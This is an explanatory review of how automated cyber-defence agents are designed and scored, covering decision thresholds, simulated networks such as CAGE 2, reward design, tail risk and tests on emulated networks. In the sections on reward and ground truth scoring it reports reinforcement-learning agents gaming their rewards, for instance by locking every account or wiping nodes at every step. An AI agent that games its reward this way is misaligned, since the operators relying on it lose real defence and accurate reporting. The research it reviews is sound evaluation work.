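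The calculation has so far assumed that a correct response works, but isolation may fail if the attacker has already reached other machines. Let q be the probability that the action works if the server is compromised. If it fails, the organisation suffers the outage and the attack continues. The response is then worthwhile only if

pq > D / (D + L).

If isolation works half the time, the required probability of compromise doubles from 10% to 20%. For the vital server, pq (the probability of compromise times the probability that isolation works) has to exceed 80%, so isolation that works less than 80% of the time can't be justified even if the compromise is certain. An operator who sees only "95% likely to be compromised" can't tell whether isolation works often enough, because that figure doesn't include the probability that it works.

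Some research systems keep the two probabilities separate. *Autonomic Intrusion Response in Distributed Computing using Big Data* (2018) chooses the response with the highest expected utility, using a separate probability that each response will work. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) assigns each action a cost and a chance of stopping the attack, and its defender takes the lowest-cost action first. Gao and colleagues' agent runs simulations before acting for the same purpose, though its model of the network may be inaccurate.

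*A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) models a defender who can wait, defend or reset the system. As the defence becomes less effective, it remains the best choice over a narrower range of costs. A defence that never works has the same effect as waiting but costs more. Even a defence that nearly always works can be the wrong choice if it is expensive compared with a reset. The defender may then do better to wait and reset the system after an attack succeeds, especially when attacks are frequent.

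### Acting while the evidence is still arriving

The formula treats an alert as a single decision, but an operator can also wait half a minute and see what happens next. Researchers model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the defender can't see whether an intrusion is under way. The defender estimates the probability of an intrusion and updates it with each new observation. It then chooses the action with the best expected total outcome, taking into account later chances to act.

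Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, built such a defender for a working replica of a network with 31 components. Every 30 seconds, it counts severe alerts, lesser alerts and login attempts, and updates the probability that an intrusion has begun. It then either continues or takes the next of three actions:

1. revoke all user certificates, which recovers stolen accounts
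2. block the addresses that the intrusion detector has flagged
3. close the gateway to all outside traffic

The defender earns a point for every interval it maintains service, loses points while an intruder is active, and gains points for acting against a real intrusion. Hammar and Stadler proved that the best policy sets a threshold for how sure the defender must be of an intrusion before each action, and that each threshold is at least as high as the one before. With several actions, the proof assumes, roughly, that more alerts are always stronger evidence of an intrusion. Closing the gateway comes last because it ends the service along with the attack.

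In simulation, the learned thresholds did better than an established method with a single threshold of 75%, and nearly matched a defender that knew exactly when the intrusion began. This is good evidence for separate thresholds, but the simulation was easy for the defender. The attackers followed fixed scripts, and Hammar and Stadler chose the order of the defender's actions, so it learned only when to take them.

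*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) also covers the choice of action, using CAGE-2, a cyber gym. The defender can analyse a machine, start a decoy service, remove malware or restore the machine. Each step carries penalties for downtime and intrusion, which depend on the part of the network affected. Analysing a machine is an automated alternative to asking a person, since the defender uses a turn to get a more accurate probability estimate.

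### Where the calculation can go wrong

The first difficulty is putting numbers on the harm done by an attack and by the response to it. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, tested several agents on 37 virtual machines with simulated staff. An outside party had rated each machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At every step, the penalty for a compromised machine was the sum of its confidentiality and integrity ratings, and the penalty for a machine the defender had shut down was its availability rating. The researchers assumed that cutting a machine off from other parts of the network deserved half the penalty of shutting it down.

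One simulated attacker headed straight for the payroll server. Against it, the defender lost 2,883 points on average by doing nothing, 5,812 with the best automated agent, and 9,525 with a simple rule that responded to every alert. The agents limited the attack, but they also shut down and cut off so many healthy machines that they lost more points than they saved. Against an attacker that roamed more widely, the defender lost 10,875 points by doing nothing and 8,597 with the best agent.

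These rankings depend heavily on the costs assigned to compromises and downtime. Based on the average results, compromises would have to cost about 3.4 times as much, relative to downtime, before the best agent did better than doing nothing against the first attacker. Against the second, the agent would still do better if compromises cost nearly 30% less. A defender rarely knows which kind of attacker is in the network, so L is uncertain even if every machine's rating is right. Nyberg and colleagues also doubt that a single cost figure can express everything that users and operators need.

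*Survivor* (2019), a system that restores computers after an intrusion, rates costs in words such as "low" and "high" rather than numbers, because its designers assume that organisations lack accurate asset values and records of past intrusions. These ratings are enough to choose the less disruptive of two adequate responses, but not to calculate a threshold such as 10%.

Rough numbers are often good enough, though. If the supply server's L could be anywhere from 60 to 540, the threshold lies between 3.6% and 25%. Whatever the value of L in that range, isolation beats doing nothing when the probability is above 25%, and doesn't when it is below 3.6%. The decision depends on the exact value of L only for alerts in between, so those are natural candidates for review.

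Errors that affect many machines at once are a more serious problem. Suppose a software update triggers the same alert on 100 machines, and the agent estimates a 60% chance that each is compromised. If its errors were independent, isolating all of them would disconnect about 40 healthy machines, and rarely more than 50. But the same update caused all the alerts, so probably either every machine is compromised or none is. In that case, isolating them all has a 40% chance of disconnecting 100 healthy machines.

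If an agent acts on 100 machines, each with a 60% probability of being under attack, the expected number of wrongful responses is 40 whether its errors are independent or shared by the whole group. But the harm may be very different if the organisation can work around 40 missing machines and comes to a halt without 100. If a wrongful response does 20 points of harm per machine and a missed attack does 180, the threshold for acting is 10%. If losing all 100 machines at once does 72,000 points of harm instead of 2,000, the threshold for the group is 80%, and a probability of 60% is not enough. The agent should treat a group with shared errors as one decision. Asking a person is also especially useful here, because checking one or two machines largely settles the question for all of them.

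Spare copies of an application don't protect against an error that affects all of them. In Gijsen and colleagues' design, a false alert that hit all four copies would restart all four. Repeated restarts can also make the interruptions longer. In their experiments, the software that manages the copies began delaying restarts after five in quick succession, so the sixth interruption lasted more than the usual ten seconds. They consider how to quantify the gains and harms of automatic responses an open question.

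Rare catastrophes cause the most trouble because they can account for most of L without appearing in anyone's records. Suppose that 99 attacks in 100 would each cause a loss of 80 points if nobody responded, and the remaining one would cause a loss of 10,080. The average loss is 180, and more than half of it comes from the one severe attack. An organisation that bases its estimate on 100 past incidents has a better than one-in-three chance of having seen no severe attack. Having seen none, it would set L at 80 and the threshold at 20%. If 5% of attacks were actually severe, L would be 580 and the right threshold about 3%.

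D has a similar tail, because an isolation that is a nuisance on most nights could coincide with an emergency. Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense of the Future*, lists death and destruction among the losses an unopposed attacker could cause. Weighing lives against delayed fuel requests is a moral judgement that more data won't settle. A commander may also reasonably refuse a small chance of disaster even when the average loss favours accepting it.

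Averages can also hide differences between detectors. Cui and colleagues compare two classifiers that are equally accurate and rank cases equally well. Each makes one serious mistake about a healthy case, with the first giving it a 70% probability of being unhealthy and the second 80%. With a response threshold of 75%, only the second mistake would trigger a wrongful response.

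## How response agents are scored in simulated networks

A calibrated probability and a well-chosen threshold help with one decision, but a response agent makes dozens during an intrusion, and each changes the situation for the next. A buyer therefore also needs to know how well the agent performs over a whole attack. Real intrusions are too rare and too costly to provide that evidence, and an agent that learns by trial and error must make its mistakes where they do no harm. Researchers therefore train and test these agents in simulated networks called cyber gyms.

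### How a cyber gym works

A gym divides time into steps. At each step, the agent receives an observation, a list of numbers describing what the defender's sensors detect, and chooses one action. The simulator calculates the effects of the agent's action and the attacker's move, then gives the agent a reward. After a fixed number of steps, often 100, the episode ends and the network resets. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to raise the total reward per episode.

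*Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (2022) introduced Yawning Titan, a simulator that reduces a network to nodes and the links between them. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) uses it to simulate a line of up to 50 nodes with one fixed entry point. The attacker attacks in 90% of steps, always successfully, and does nothing in the rest. The defender sees how the nodes connect and which are compromised. It can scan the network, restore a node or, in some experiments, place a decoy to delay the attacker.

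CAGE 2 is closer to an office network. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes it as 13 machines that support a factory. Five are staff computers, four are in an enterprise section (three servers and the defender's own machine), and four are in an operational section, including the server the factory depends on. The attacker begins with full control of one staff computer, which the defender can never win back. To advance, the attacker finds other machines, identifies the services they run, exploits a weakness in one and raises its access to full control. Once it controls the operational server, it can disrupt the factory.

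The gym comes with three scripted attackers. "B-line" starts with the network layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. "Meander" starts without it and tries to take over every machine in one section before moving to the next. "Sleep" does nothing, which tests whether the defender leaves a healthy network alone.

The defender's observation consists of 52 bits, four for each machine. Two of its actions, doing nothing and monitoring the whole network, need no target. The other eleven apply to a chosen machine: analyse it, remove malware, restore it, or set up one of eight kinds of decoy. That makes 2 + (13 × 11) = 145 possible actions. Removing malware fails once the attacker has full control, whereas restoring the machine still works but carries a penalty. The reward at each step is

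−0.1 × (ordinary machines under the attacker's control − 1) − (servers under its control) − (1 if the defender restored a machine) − (10 if the attacker disrupted the operational server).

The "− 1" in the first bracket excludes the computer that the attacker always holds, so a perfect episode scores zero. If the attacker controls three ordinary machines and one server, and the defender restores another machine, the step scores −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2. If the attacker also disrupts the operational server, the step scores −12.2.

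CAGE 2 is one of a series of public competitions run by The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge* page dates the first competition to August 2021 and the second to April 2022. Both used the same 13-machine network, but the second offered each side more actions. The third, from September 2022, moved to a network of drones. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* returned to a defence company's network and introduced several defending agents that must work together. Researchers still use CAGE 2 more than the others.

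### Why average reward is a poor basis for confidence

The organisers of the second competition ran each entry against every attacker for 30, 50 and 100 steps, with 1,000 episodes of each combination, and compared average total rewards. Most later studies report the same kind of average, which is easy to compute but can hide the failures a buyer cares about.

The winner of the first competition averaged −8.09 points against the B-line attacker over 100 steps. The defender loses 10 points for each step that the operational server is compromised, so *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that "on average" the attacker never compromised it. But an agent would also average −8 if it lost 3 points in every episode and another 100 in one episode out of twenty, when the server was compromised for ten steps.

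Averaging scores over attackers also hides differences between agents. In Kiely and colleagues' 100-step results, one agent lost about 14 points against the B-line attacker and 17 against Meander, while another lost about 11 and 19. Both average roughly −15, but the first agent mostly analysed machines and removed malware, whereas the second relied on decoys. An operator might have good reason to prefer one of these strategies, but could not tell from the average that they differ.

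The reward may also be a bad measure of what the operator wants. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, companies and government. It warns that average reward shows only how well an agent has optimised the reward function, not whether the function was right. An agent can collect points without defending anything useful, which researchers call reward hacking. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 papers on reinforcement learning in security, gives the example of a policy that locks every account.

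The weights in these rewards are mostly guesses. CAGE 2 penalises restoring any machine as much as losing a server for one step or a staff computer for ten. Bates and colleagues suspect that this teaches agents to leave staff computers infected, even though the attacker has to pass through them. Their agents trained on the standard reward restored enterprise machines 57 times per 100-step episode and staff computers only 16 times. Yawning Titan's original reward deducts 10 points for isolating a node and 1 for restoring it, and gives half a point for doing nothing, with no clear justification for any of these values. These values are the gym's equivalent of D and L, the costs of a wrongful response and of an attack, and a buyer's own costs may be very different.

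Software errors can distort the average as well. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found in *CybORG++* that, in the original CAGE 2, only certain kinds of attack reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine, and the defender's observations sometimes omitted an attack. They released a corrected version and a much faster reimplementation, MiniCAGE.

### Compromises hidden within a step

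Even a bug-free gym can miss compromises, because it computes the reward at the end of each step. Suppose the attacker holds two nodes and takes a third, and the defender then restores one of the three in the same step. The reward and the next observation reflect only the two nodes that are still compromised when the step ends.

Bates and colleagues' ground truth score counts compromised nodes both in the middle of the step and at the end, and takes the larger number:

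ground truth score = max(compromised mid-step, compromised at the end) = max(3, 2) = 3.

A lower score is better. The score doesn't depend on the reward used to train the agent, so researchers can use it to compare agents trained in different ways.

The ground truth score can differ greatly from ordinary reward. In one set of Yawning Titan experiments, the attacker always moved first and the agent earned a point for every step that ended with no compromised node. Agents learned to restore the attacked node immediately and earned the maximum of 100 points per episode. Their ground truth score was 0.90, because a node had been compromised during 90% of the steps. On a real network, an attacker may need only a brief compromise to steal a password.

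The order of moves matters because real attackers don't take turns. Bates and colleagues also tested agents with the defender always moving first, and with a varying order that sometimes let the attacker move twice in a row. Agents trained with the best reward scored 0.90 when the attacker always moved first and 4.50 when the order varied, even though in both cases they had trained under the conditions they were tested in. A simulation with a fixed order can therefore make the defender's task look much easier than it is.

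The ground truth score also has a serious gap because it ignores harm done by the defender. The agents that scored 0.90 restored a node in all 100 steps of every episode. The attacker was idle in about ten steps in each episode and the earlier compromises were already gone, so about ten restorations must have hit healthy nodes. Nobody could run a network on which software wipes a machine at every step. The score also requires complete knowledge of which machines are compromised, which security teams don't have on a live network.

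### What sparse and dense rewards produced

Bates and colleagues used the new score to test whether detailed rewards produce better defenders. A dense reward gives feedback at nearly every step, usually through a long list of penalties. A sparse reward responds only to a few important situations. They compared five:

- **Clean network:** +1 when no node is compromised.
- **Total loss:** −1 when every node is compromised.
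- **Clean network and total loss:** both of these rules together.
- **Per node:** −1 for each compromised node.
- **Per node and action:** the per-node penalty plus charges for the defender's actions, as in most existing gyms.

The "clean network" and "total loss" rewards are sparse, whether used separately or combined. For MiniCAGE, "clean network" also required the attacker to remain among the staff computers, and "total loss" meant the operational server was disrupted. The standard CAGE 2 reward served as the "per node and action" version.

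For every setting, the researchers trained 25 agents from different random starting points and tested each on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The study took about 1,478 processor-days, which helps explain why such thorough testing is rare. The Yawning Titan results below are averages over networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 nodes and all three orders of moves, with decoys available.

| Reward in Yawning Titan | Average ground truth score | Worst 5% | Spread between training runs |
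|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network | 2.69 | 2.87 | 0.12 |
| Total loss | 10.29 | 10.90 | 0.17 |
| Clean network and total loss | 2.00 | 2.16 | 0.19 |
| Per node | 6.29 | 6.60 | 0.12 |
| Per node and action | 6.21 | 6.52 | 0.31 |

Rewarding a clean network clearly worked best, with or without the penalty for total loss. The penalty did badly by itself because an agent that improves rarely triggers it and so has little to learn from. A second learning algorithm produced broadly similar results. How sparse the rewards are also seems to matter more than whether they are positive or negative. On a 10-node network, subtracting a point from every "clean network" reward changed the results little, and making the per-node reward positive didn't make it competitive.

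MiniCAGE produced a less tidy result. The table adds how often the attacker disrupted the operational server.

| Reward in MiniCAGE | Average ground truth score | Worst 5% | Spread between training runs | Server disruptions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Total loss | 2.77 | 3.64 | 0.19 | 4.93 |
| Clean network and total loss | 1.35 | 2.93 | 0.47 | 2.56 |
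| Standard CAGE 2 reward | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

The clean-network reward had the best average, but only by 0.12 of a machine. Its worst cases were about 50% worse than those of the standard reward, and the attacker disrupted the operational server about nine times as often. Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards partly because such rewards lower risk. This was true in their Yawning Titan results, but not in the worst cases in MiniCAGE.

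They still prefer the clean-network agents because those agents kept the attacker away from important machines. With them, the attacker gained full control of an enterprise machine 1.3 times per episode, compared with 21.8 times under the standard reward. They consider it untenable in practice to give up the enterprise section to save one server. That is a reasonable judgement for many organisations, but if the server's failure would stop a military operation, a commander may well prefer the agent that almost never lets it fail.

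Scoring the agents with the standard CAGE 2 reward doesn't clearly show which are better either. The clean-network agents had a worse mean score per step (−1.37 against −0.99) but a better median (−0.97 against −1.09). Bates and colleagues attribute the poor mean to disruptions of the operational server, but 0.28 disruptions per episode would lower the score by less than 0.03 points per step, so something else probably contributed. Disruptions rose from 0.28 to 2.56 per episode after an explicit penalty for them was added, so a penalty that looks sensible doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour.

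The study also tested only two learning algorithms, used attackers that follow fixed scripts, and included only the B-line attacker in its MiniCAGE experiments. Every episode began with a clean or nearly clean network, so agents trained with sparse rewards could earn points from the start, an advantage they may not have elsewhere. An agent that starts halfway through an intrusion would find it harder to learn from sparse rewards.

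### Variation between training runs

Two agents with the same design, reward and simulator can turn out very differently, because training starts from random settings and the agent tries random actions along the way. In a review of 66 papers by McFadden and colleagues, 38 didn't discuss more than one training run, and only 22 analysed the variation properly. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

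Bates and colleagues calculate the spread in the tables from each run's average reward over the last fifth of training, which they rescale by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. The spread is the width of the range that contains the middle half of the runs. Rescaling lets them compare rewards with different units, but it removes the size of the differences, so the raw scores are easier to interpret.

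The gap between the average and best agents is clearest in the 50-node network with a varying order of moves. The 25 agents trained on the clean-network reward averaged 27 compromised nodes, while the best of them had 0.94. A vendor that published only its best run would describe an excellent defender, even though the same training usually produced a poor one.

Choosing the best training run is legitimate if the vendor delivers that exact agent and tests it again on fresh episodes. But if the customer's network later changes and the vendor retrains the agent, the new agent's performance again depends partly on chance, so the old agent's results are weak evidence about it.

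### Tail risk

Tail risk, also called conditional value at risk, is the average result in the worst few per cent of cases. At the 5% level, an evaluator with 1,000 test episodes averages the worst 50.

Suppose one agent loses 10 points in every episode, while another loses 5 points in each of 990 episodes and 505 in each of the other 10. Both lose 10 points per episode on average, but over the worst 5% of episodes, the consistent agent loses an average of 10 points and the erratic one loses 105.

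Tail risk and the spread between training runs measure different things. A training method could reliably produce agents that each fail badly once in a hundred attacks, or it could produce some agents that never fail badly and others that always do. Tail risk also depends on the score used to calculate it. In MiniCAGE, Bates and colleagues calculated it from the number of compromised machines, so an episode where the attacker held three unimportant computers would count as worse than one where the attacker held only the operational server.

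### Scoring an agent against the operator's priorities

Security specialists often divide their aims into confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it correct) and availability (keeping services running). The right balance varies between organisations and can change during an attack. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) tried to make a trained agent follow whichever priority the operator chooses.

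One version of the CAGE 2 simulation has 16 machines, including an authentication server, a database server and a web server. Confidentiality depends on the authentication and database servers, integrity on the authentication and web servers, and availability on all three. The ordinary reward does not account for these servers, so training on it gives an agent no incentive to protect them.

The researchers compared three ways of changing its behaviour:

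- **Steering:** a separate rule rates each action by how much it helps the chosen priority, and the agent mixes these ratings with its original policy. At full steering, it follows only the ratings.
- **Adaptive steering:** the agent follows its original policy until it sees that an attacker has hit a priority server, then switches to full steering until the server is safe.
- **Training bonus:** the agent learns from the start with extra reward for actions that help the priority.

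The alignment score is the share of steps in which the agent chooses an action that fits the priority. If 150 of 200 actions fit, the score is 0.75. The resilience drop measures damage to the three servers. It comes from Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, and its basic form is

resilience drop = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ Nⱼ × cost(i, j).

Here, Nⱼ is the number of steps in which the attacker disrupted server j, cost(i, j) is the harm this does to aim i, and wᵢ is the importance of that aim. Dividing by the largest possible total gives a figure between 0 and 1, where lower is better. Mujtaba and colleagues gave confidentiality a weight of 0.6 and the other two aims 0.2 each, with equal costs. If the attacker disrupts the database server in half of the steps, this harms both confidentiality and availability, and the drop is (0.6 + 0.2) ×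 0.5 = 0.4.

The main results are averages over five trained agents and 100 episodes of 200 steps, against an attacker that goes after the three servers.

| Agent | Alignment score | CAGE reward | Resilience drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors only, never responds | 0 | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Original agent | 0 | −588 | 0.61 |
| Confidentiality, full steering | 1.00 | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Confidentiality, adaptive steering | 0.52 | −970 | 0.28 |
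| Confidentiality, training bonus | 0.90 | −723 | 0.27 |
| Integrity, full steering | 1.00 | −3,576 | 0.51 |
| Integrity, adaptive steering | 0.52 | −903 | 0.54 |
| Integrity, training bonus | 0.94 | −653 | 0.55 |
| Availability, full steering | 1.00 | −5,492 | 0.09 |
| Availability, adaptive steering | 0.52 | −1,842 | 0.08 |
| Availability, training bonus | 0.89 | −1,146 | 0.01 |

On this small network, the training bonus usually offered the best combination of reward and resilience, but it requires a new agent whenever priorities change. It also stopped working on larger networks. With 61 machines, the confidentiality agent's alignment score fell from 0.90 to 0.06, and the availability agent's fell to zero. Adaptive steering's alignment score stayed at about 0.52, and against the attacker in the table it lost far less reward than full steering. However, it reacts only after the attacker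 has hit a priority server.

### Why a high alignment score doesn't prove a good outcome

With full steering, the agent scored a perfect 1.00 for alignment on all three priorities, but its results ranged from very good to barely useful. For integrity, the resilience drop improved only from 0.61 to 0.51. On the three larger networks, the drop stayed within 0.01 of the original agent's, even though the alignment score was still 1.00.

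The agent may still have protected integrity. It probably guarded the authentication and web servers and left the database server exposed. Under the study's weights, each step of disruption counts 0.8 for the database server but only 0.4 for the web server, which a confidentiality agent leaves exposed. With equal weights for the three aims, integrity and confidentiality would probably have scored about the same. A buyer therefore needs to know the weights before comparing two resilience figures, and should preferably set them.

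For availability, full steering protected the three servers well but did great damage to the rest of the network. Its CAGE reward was −5,492, far below the −3,199 of an agent that never responds. The penalty for restoring machines can total at most 200 points over 200 steps, so nearly all of the loss must come from the attacker acting freely outside the three servers. With 61 machines, full steering scored −47,764, compared with −9,248 for doing nothing.

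The alignment score measures which actions the agent chose, not whether they worked or came in time. With adaptive steering, the agent chose a fitting action in only about half of the steps, but it limited the damage about as well as it did with full steering. Most of the extra fitting actions under full steering therefore apparently achieved little.

For steered agents, the alignment score is also nearly circular. The steering rule rates actions by how much they contribute to the priority, and the score is based on how often the agent chose actions that contribute. An agent that follows only the rule scores 1.00, and one that gives it half the weight scores between 0.50 and 0.53, whatever the size of the network. These results confirm that the steering software works as intended, but they are hardly any evidence of how well the agent defends the network.

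### Which metrics a buyer should ask for

A buyer should ask for all of the following metrics from the same version of the agent and the same test episodes. Otherwise a vendor could report each metric from whichever version scored best on it.

| Metric | What it tells the buyer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward against each attacker, beside the result of doing nothing | Whether responding is better than not responding | Rare disasters, and any harm the reward doesn't count |
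| Ground truth score with a varying order of moves | How many machines the attacker held, even briefly | Which machines they were, and harm from the agent's own actions |
| Wrongful responses and lost service time, by type of action | How much the defence disrupts normal work | Whether it stopped the attacker |
| Disruptions of each critical service | Whether the most important machines kept running | Damage to the rest of the network |
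| Results of every training run, preferably 20 or more | Whether retraining is likely to produce a similar agent | How often one particular agent fails badly |
| Average of the worst 5% of episodes | How bad the bad cases are | Attacks that the gym doesn't simulate |
| Resilience drop with the buyer's own weights | Damage to the services and aims the buyer cares about | Machines outside the calculation |
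| Alignment score | Whether the agent's choices follow the stated priority | Whether those choices did any good |

The most important measure missing from the studies by Bates and Mujtaba and their colleagues is the number of wrongful responses. Bates and colleagues report that agents in MiniCAGE restored a machine between 29 and 86 times per 100 steps, depending on the reward, but not how many of those machines were healthy. A vendor can easily produce this number because the simulator always knows which machines are compromised. Comparing an agent with doing nothing is equally easy, and would have exposed both the availability agent and the agents in Nyberg and colleagues' tests that did more harm than the attack.

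The buyer should also check the number of episodes. With 100 episodes, the worst 5% is only five episodes, too few for a stable average. If a critical failure never occurs in 1,000 independent episodes, the buyer can be about 95% confident that it happens in fewer than 3 episodes per 1,000 against that attacker in that gym, though the rate on a live network may be quite different.

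## Whether test results hold on a real network

Completing 1,000 gym episodes without a failure puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate, but only in that gym. To apply that limit to a working network, a buyer also has to know that the gym behaves like the network and that the episodes differed enough to count as 1,000 separate tests, and there is little evidence on either point.

### What a simulation leaves out

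A simulator calculates what an attack or a response would do. An emulated network runs real operating systems and programs on virtual machines, so the attack and the response happen on running systems. Software usually takes the place of the staff and the attacker, however. A cyber range is an emulated network built for exercises and tests.

In most gyms, every action takes one step. Hicks and colleagues point out that scanning, isolating or restoring a real machine can take seconds, minutes or longer, and that the attacker carries on in the meantime. An agent that restores machines at the slightest suspicion can therefore do well in a gym where a restoration lasts one step, but badly on a network where it takes a server offline for an hour.

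Gyms also tend to give the agent information that no sensor provides, such as a list of compromised machines. Specialists at the workshop that Hicks and colleagues describe called these "magic" observations. Bates and colleagues' agents in Yawning Titan received such a list.

Sensors on a real network detect only signs of an attack, and ordinary work produces many of the same signs. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) describes an attacker who scans a company's servers, guesses a password on one of them and moves on to the database, while an administrator's routine health check produces a scan that looks just like the attacker's and a backup job opens a session on the same server. An agent trained without simulated staff never has to tell attacks from ordinary work, and never learns how much its own actions disrupt people's work.

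Commands can fail too, or do more than anyone intended. Nyberg and colleagues list what went wrong when they ran response agents on a cyber range, and the list is more instructive than most success rates:

- Some commands to shut down or isolate a machine never ran, for example because a message queue was full. The researchers had assumed that every command worked.
- Their first version of isolation also blocked the machine's alerts, so the agent could no longer see what was happening on it.
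- They had to drop an action that removed user accounts. The attacker mostly took over the main administrator account, and deleting that account broke the machine.
- The simulated staff could switch computers on, and they kept restarting machines that the agent had shut down. The researchers disabled this behaviour, which is harder to do with real staff.

*Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) notes that cyber environments have no agreed numerical measure of fidelity. A simulator advertised as "high-fidelity" might therefore include all or none of these problems, so a buyer has to ask about each.

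### What happened when agents left the simulator

Researchers keep using simulators because agents need so many steps to learn. Nyberg and colleagues trained their agents on two million simulated steps. On their range, where the agent acts at most once every 30 seconds, the same training would have taken nearly two years.

Few teams have tried their agents on anything more realistic than a simulator. Du and Kiekintveld cite an early experiment with CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE gyms, in which agents moved to a matching emulated network succeeded only 66% of the time. Nyberg and colleagues found a handful of other studies on emulated networks, all of which used fewer than ten machines and assumed a fixed layout.

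Their own experiment, on the 37-machine network described earlier, was much larger, with 134 two-hour episodes on a range that the Swedish Defence Research Agency runs. One learning agent had trained in the simulator with perfect alerts, and another in the same simulator with random errors, where each sign of attack had a 1% chance of appearing falsely and a 1% chance of going missing. The table shows the average total cost of the attack and the defence, where lower is better. The "direct" attacker heads for the payroll server, and the "roaming" attacker explores more widely.

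| Defender | Direct attacker, no staff | Direct attacker, simulated staff | Roaming attacker, no staff | Roaming attacker, simulated staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Responds to every alert | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| Trained with perfect alerts | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
| Trained with random errors | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
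| Human operators | not tested | 2,956 | not tested | 2,875 |

Adding simulated staff raised the three automated defenders' costs by 81% to 109% against the direct attacker. The staff's ordinary work set off false alerts, and the defenders responded by shutting down or disconnecting healthy machines. Adding staff made less difference against the roaming attacker, probably because its scans set off alerts on the staff computers anyway.

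With staff present, training with random errors cut the cost by 56% against the direct attacker and by 40% against the roaming one. The agent became more cautious, waiting in 94% of steps instead of 85%. Its training was still too easy, because the chance of a false sign in any one step with staff present was 3.3% on the range, more than three times the rate in the simulator. Developers could measure that rate on the customer's network before training, and it seems an obvious thing for a buyer to ask about.

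Removing some of three chosen machines before an episode made no significant difference to any agent's performance. This was a weak test of a changed layout, though, because none of the three machines was on the direct attacker's route.

Five people experienced in reading logs also defended the network, using the same two commands as the agents. Their responses cost about a fifth as much as the best agent's because they were better at recognising false alerts. They did far better than doing nothing against the roaming attacker, and about the same as doing nothing against the direct one. Only two people faced the roaming attacker, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap between the people and the agents is very large.

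A test can easily overstate how well a defender performs. In one case, a fault left the simulated attacker doing practically nothing for several rounds, and the researchers credited the agents with stopping it. They noticed only when they compared the agents with a defender that took no action. After that, they started each day by running the attacker unopposed to check that it could still succeed.

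Du and Kiekintveld train their agent on an emulated network from the start, which avoids the move from simulator to network. The agent learns a model of how the network, its users and the attacker behave, and practises mostly inside that model. The network has eight machines, and an episode of 100 steps takes about eight minutes. After three days of training, the agent's losses were about half those of two standard learning methods given the same computing power. This comparison doesn't show how much a simulator-trained agent would have lost on the same network. The attackers followed two fixed scripts, one that retreats at any sign of a decoy and one that continues. The experiment had no real users or attackers, although the paper's title refers to "operational networks".

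Developers can also narrow the gap by giving the simulator the same controls as the real system. Frazer-Nash Consultancy (2024) built paired simulated and emulated environments for this purpose. In the emulated environment, the defender acts through a commercial security product and the attacker through Cobalt Strike, a tool that professional security testers use. The defender then trains only with actions that the product can carry out.

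### A test of self-healing software

Some automated responses are simple enough to test without a simulator. Gijsen and colleagues, mostly at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested the software described earlier that restarts copies of a web application when they show signs of attack. The application runs in containers, which are isolated packages of a program and the files it needs. Kubernetes, which manages the containers, checks each one at fixed intervals, by default every 15 seconds, and restarts any that fails to reply. TNO's software runs beside each container and intercepts these checks, called probes. If it has detected an attack, it withholds the reply, and Kubernetes replaces the container with a clean copy.

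Under the detection rule, the software must detect an attempt to break in or obtain a password, and it must also detect malicious code running. Requiring both should prevent a mistyped password from causing a restart.

The full design has four web-server containers. The imagined attacker breaks into one, installs a program that mines cryptocurrency, and spreads it to the other three. An AI agent checks whether the program is still running and attacks again if a restart has removed it.

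The experiment was smaller than this design. It used one web-server container instead of four, and hand-written attack scripts. Each attack guessed a password, then injected commands into either the database or the server. The researchers ran each version ten times, with two rounds of attack and recovery per run, for a total of 40 rounds. In every round, the attack succeeded, the software detected it and the restart removed the malicious code. For the first attack in each run, detection took an average of 3.2 seconds in one version and 3.8 in the other, and the restart took just over nine seconds.

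The researchers then used a mathematical model to work out how often the software should check four containers. In the model, a container is healthy, infected or restarting, and moves between these states at random with given average times. For a single container with no infected neighbours, the share of time it stays healthy is roughly

T / (T + s + 10),

where T is the average number of seconds until an attacker compromises it, s is the time from infection to the start of the response, and 10 is the restart time. If an attacker needs a minute and s is 10 seconds, the container is healthy for 60/80, or 75%, of the time. This was also the researchers' target for the group, an average of three healthy containers out of four.

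The target is much harder to reach when an infection can spread between containers. If the attacker takes a minute to get in and the infection takes 15 seconds to spread, s has to be about 3 seconds. If getting in takes ten minutes, s can be 18 seconds. The researchers conclude that the target is achievable in every case they modelled.

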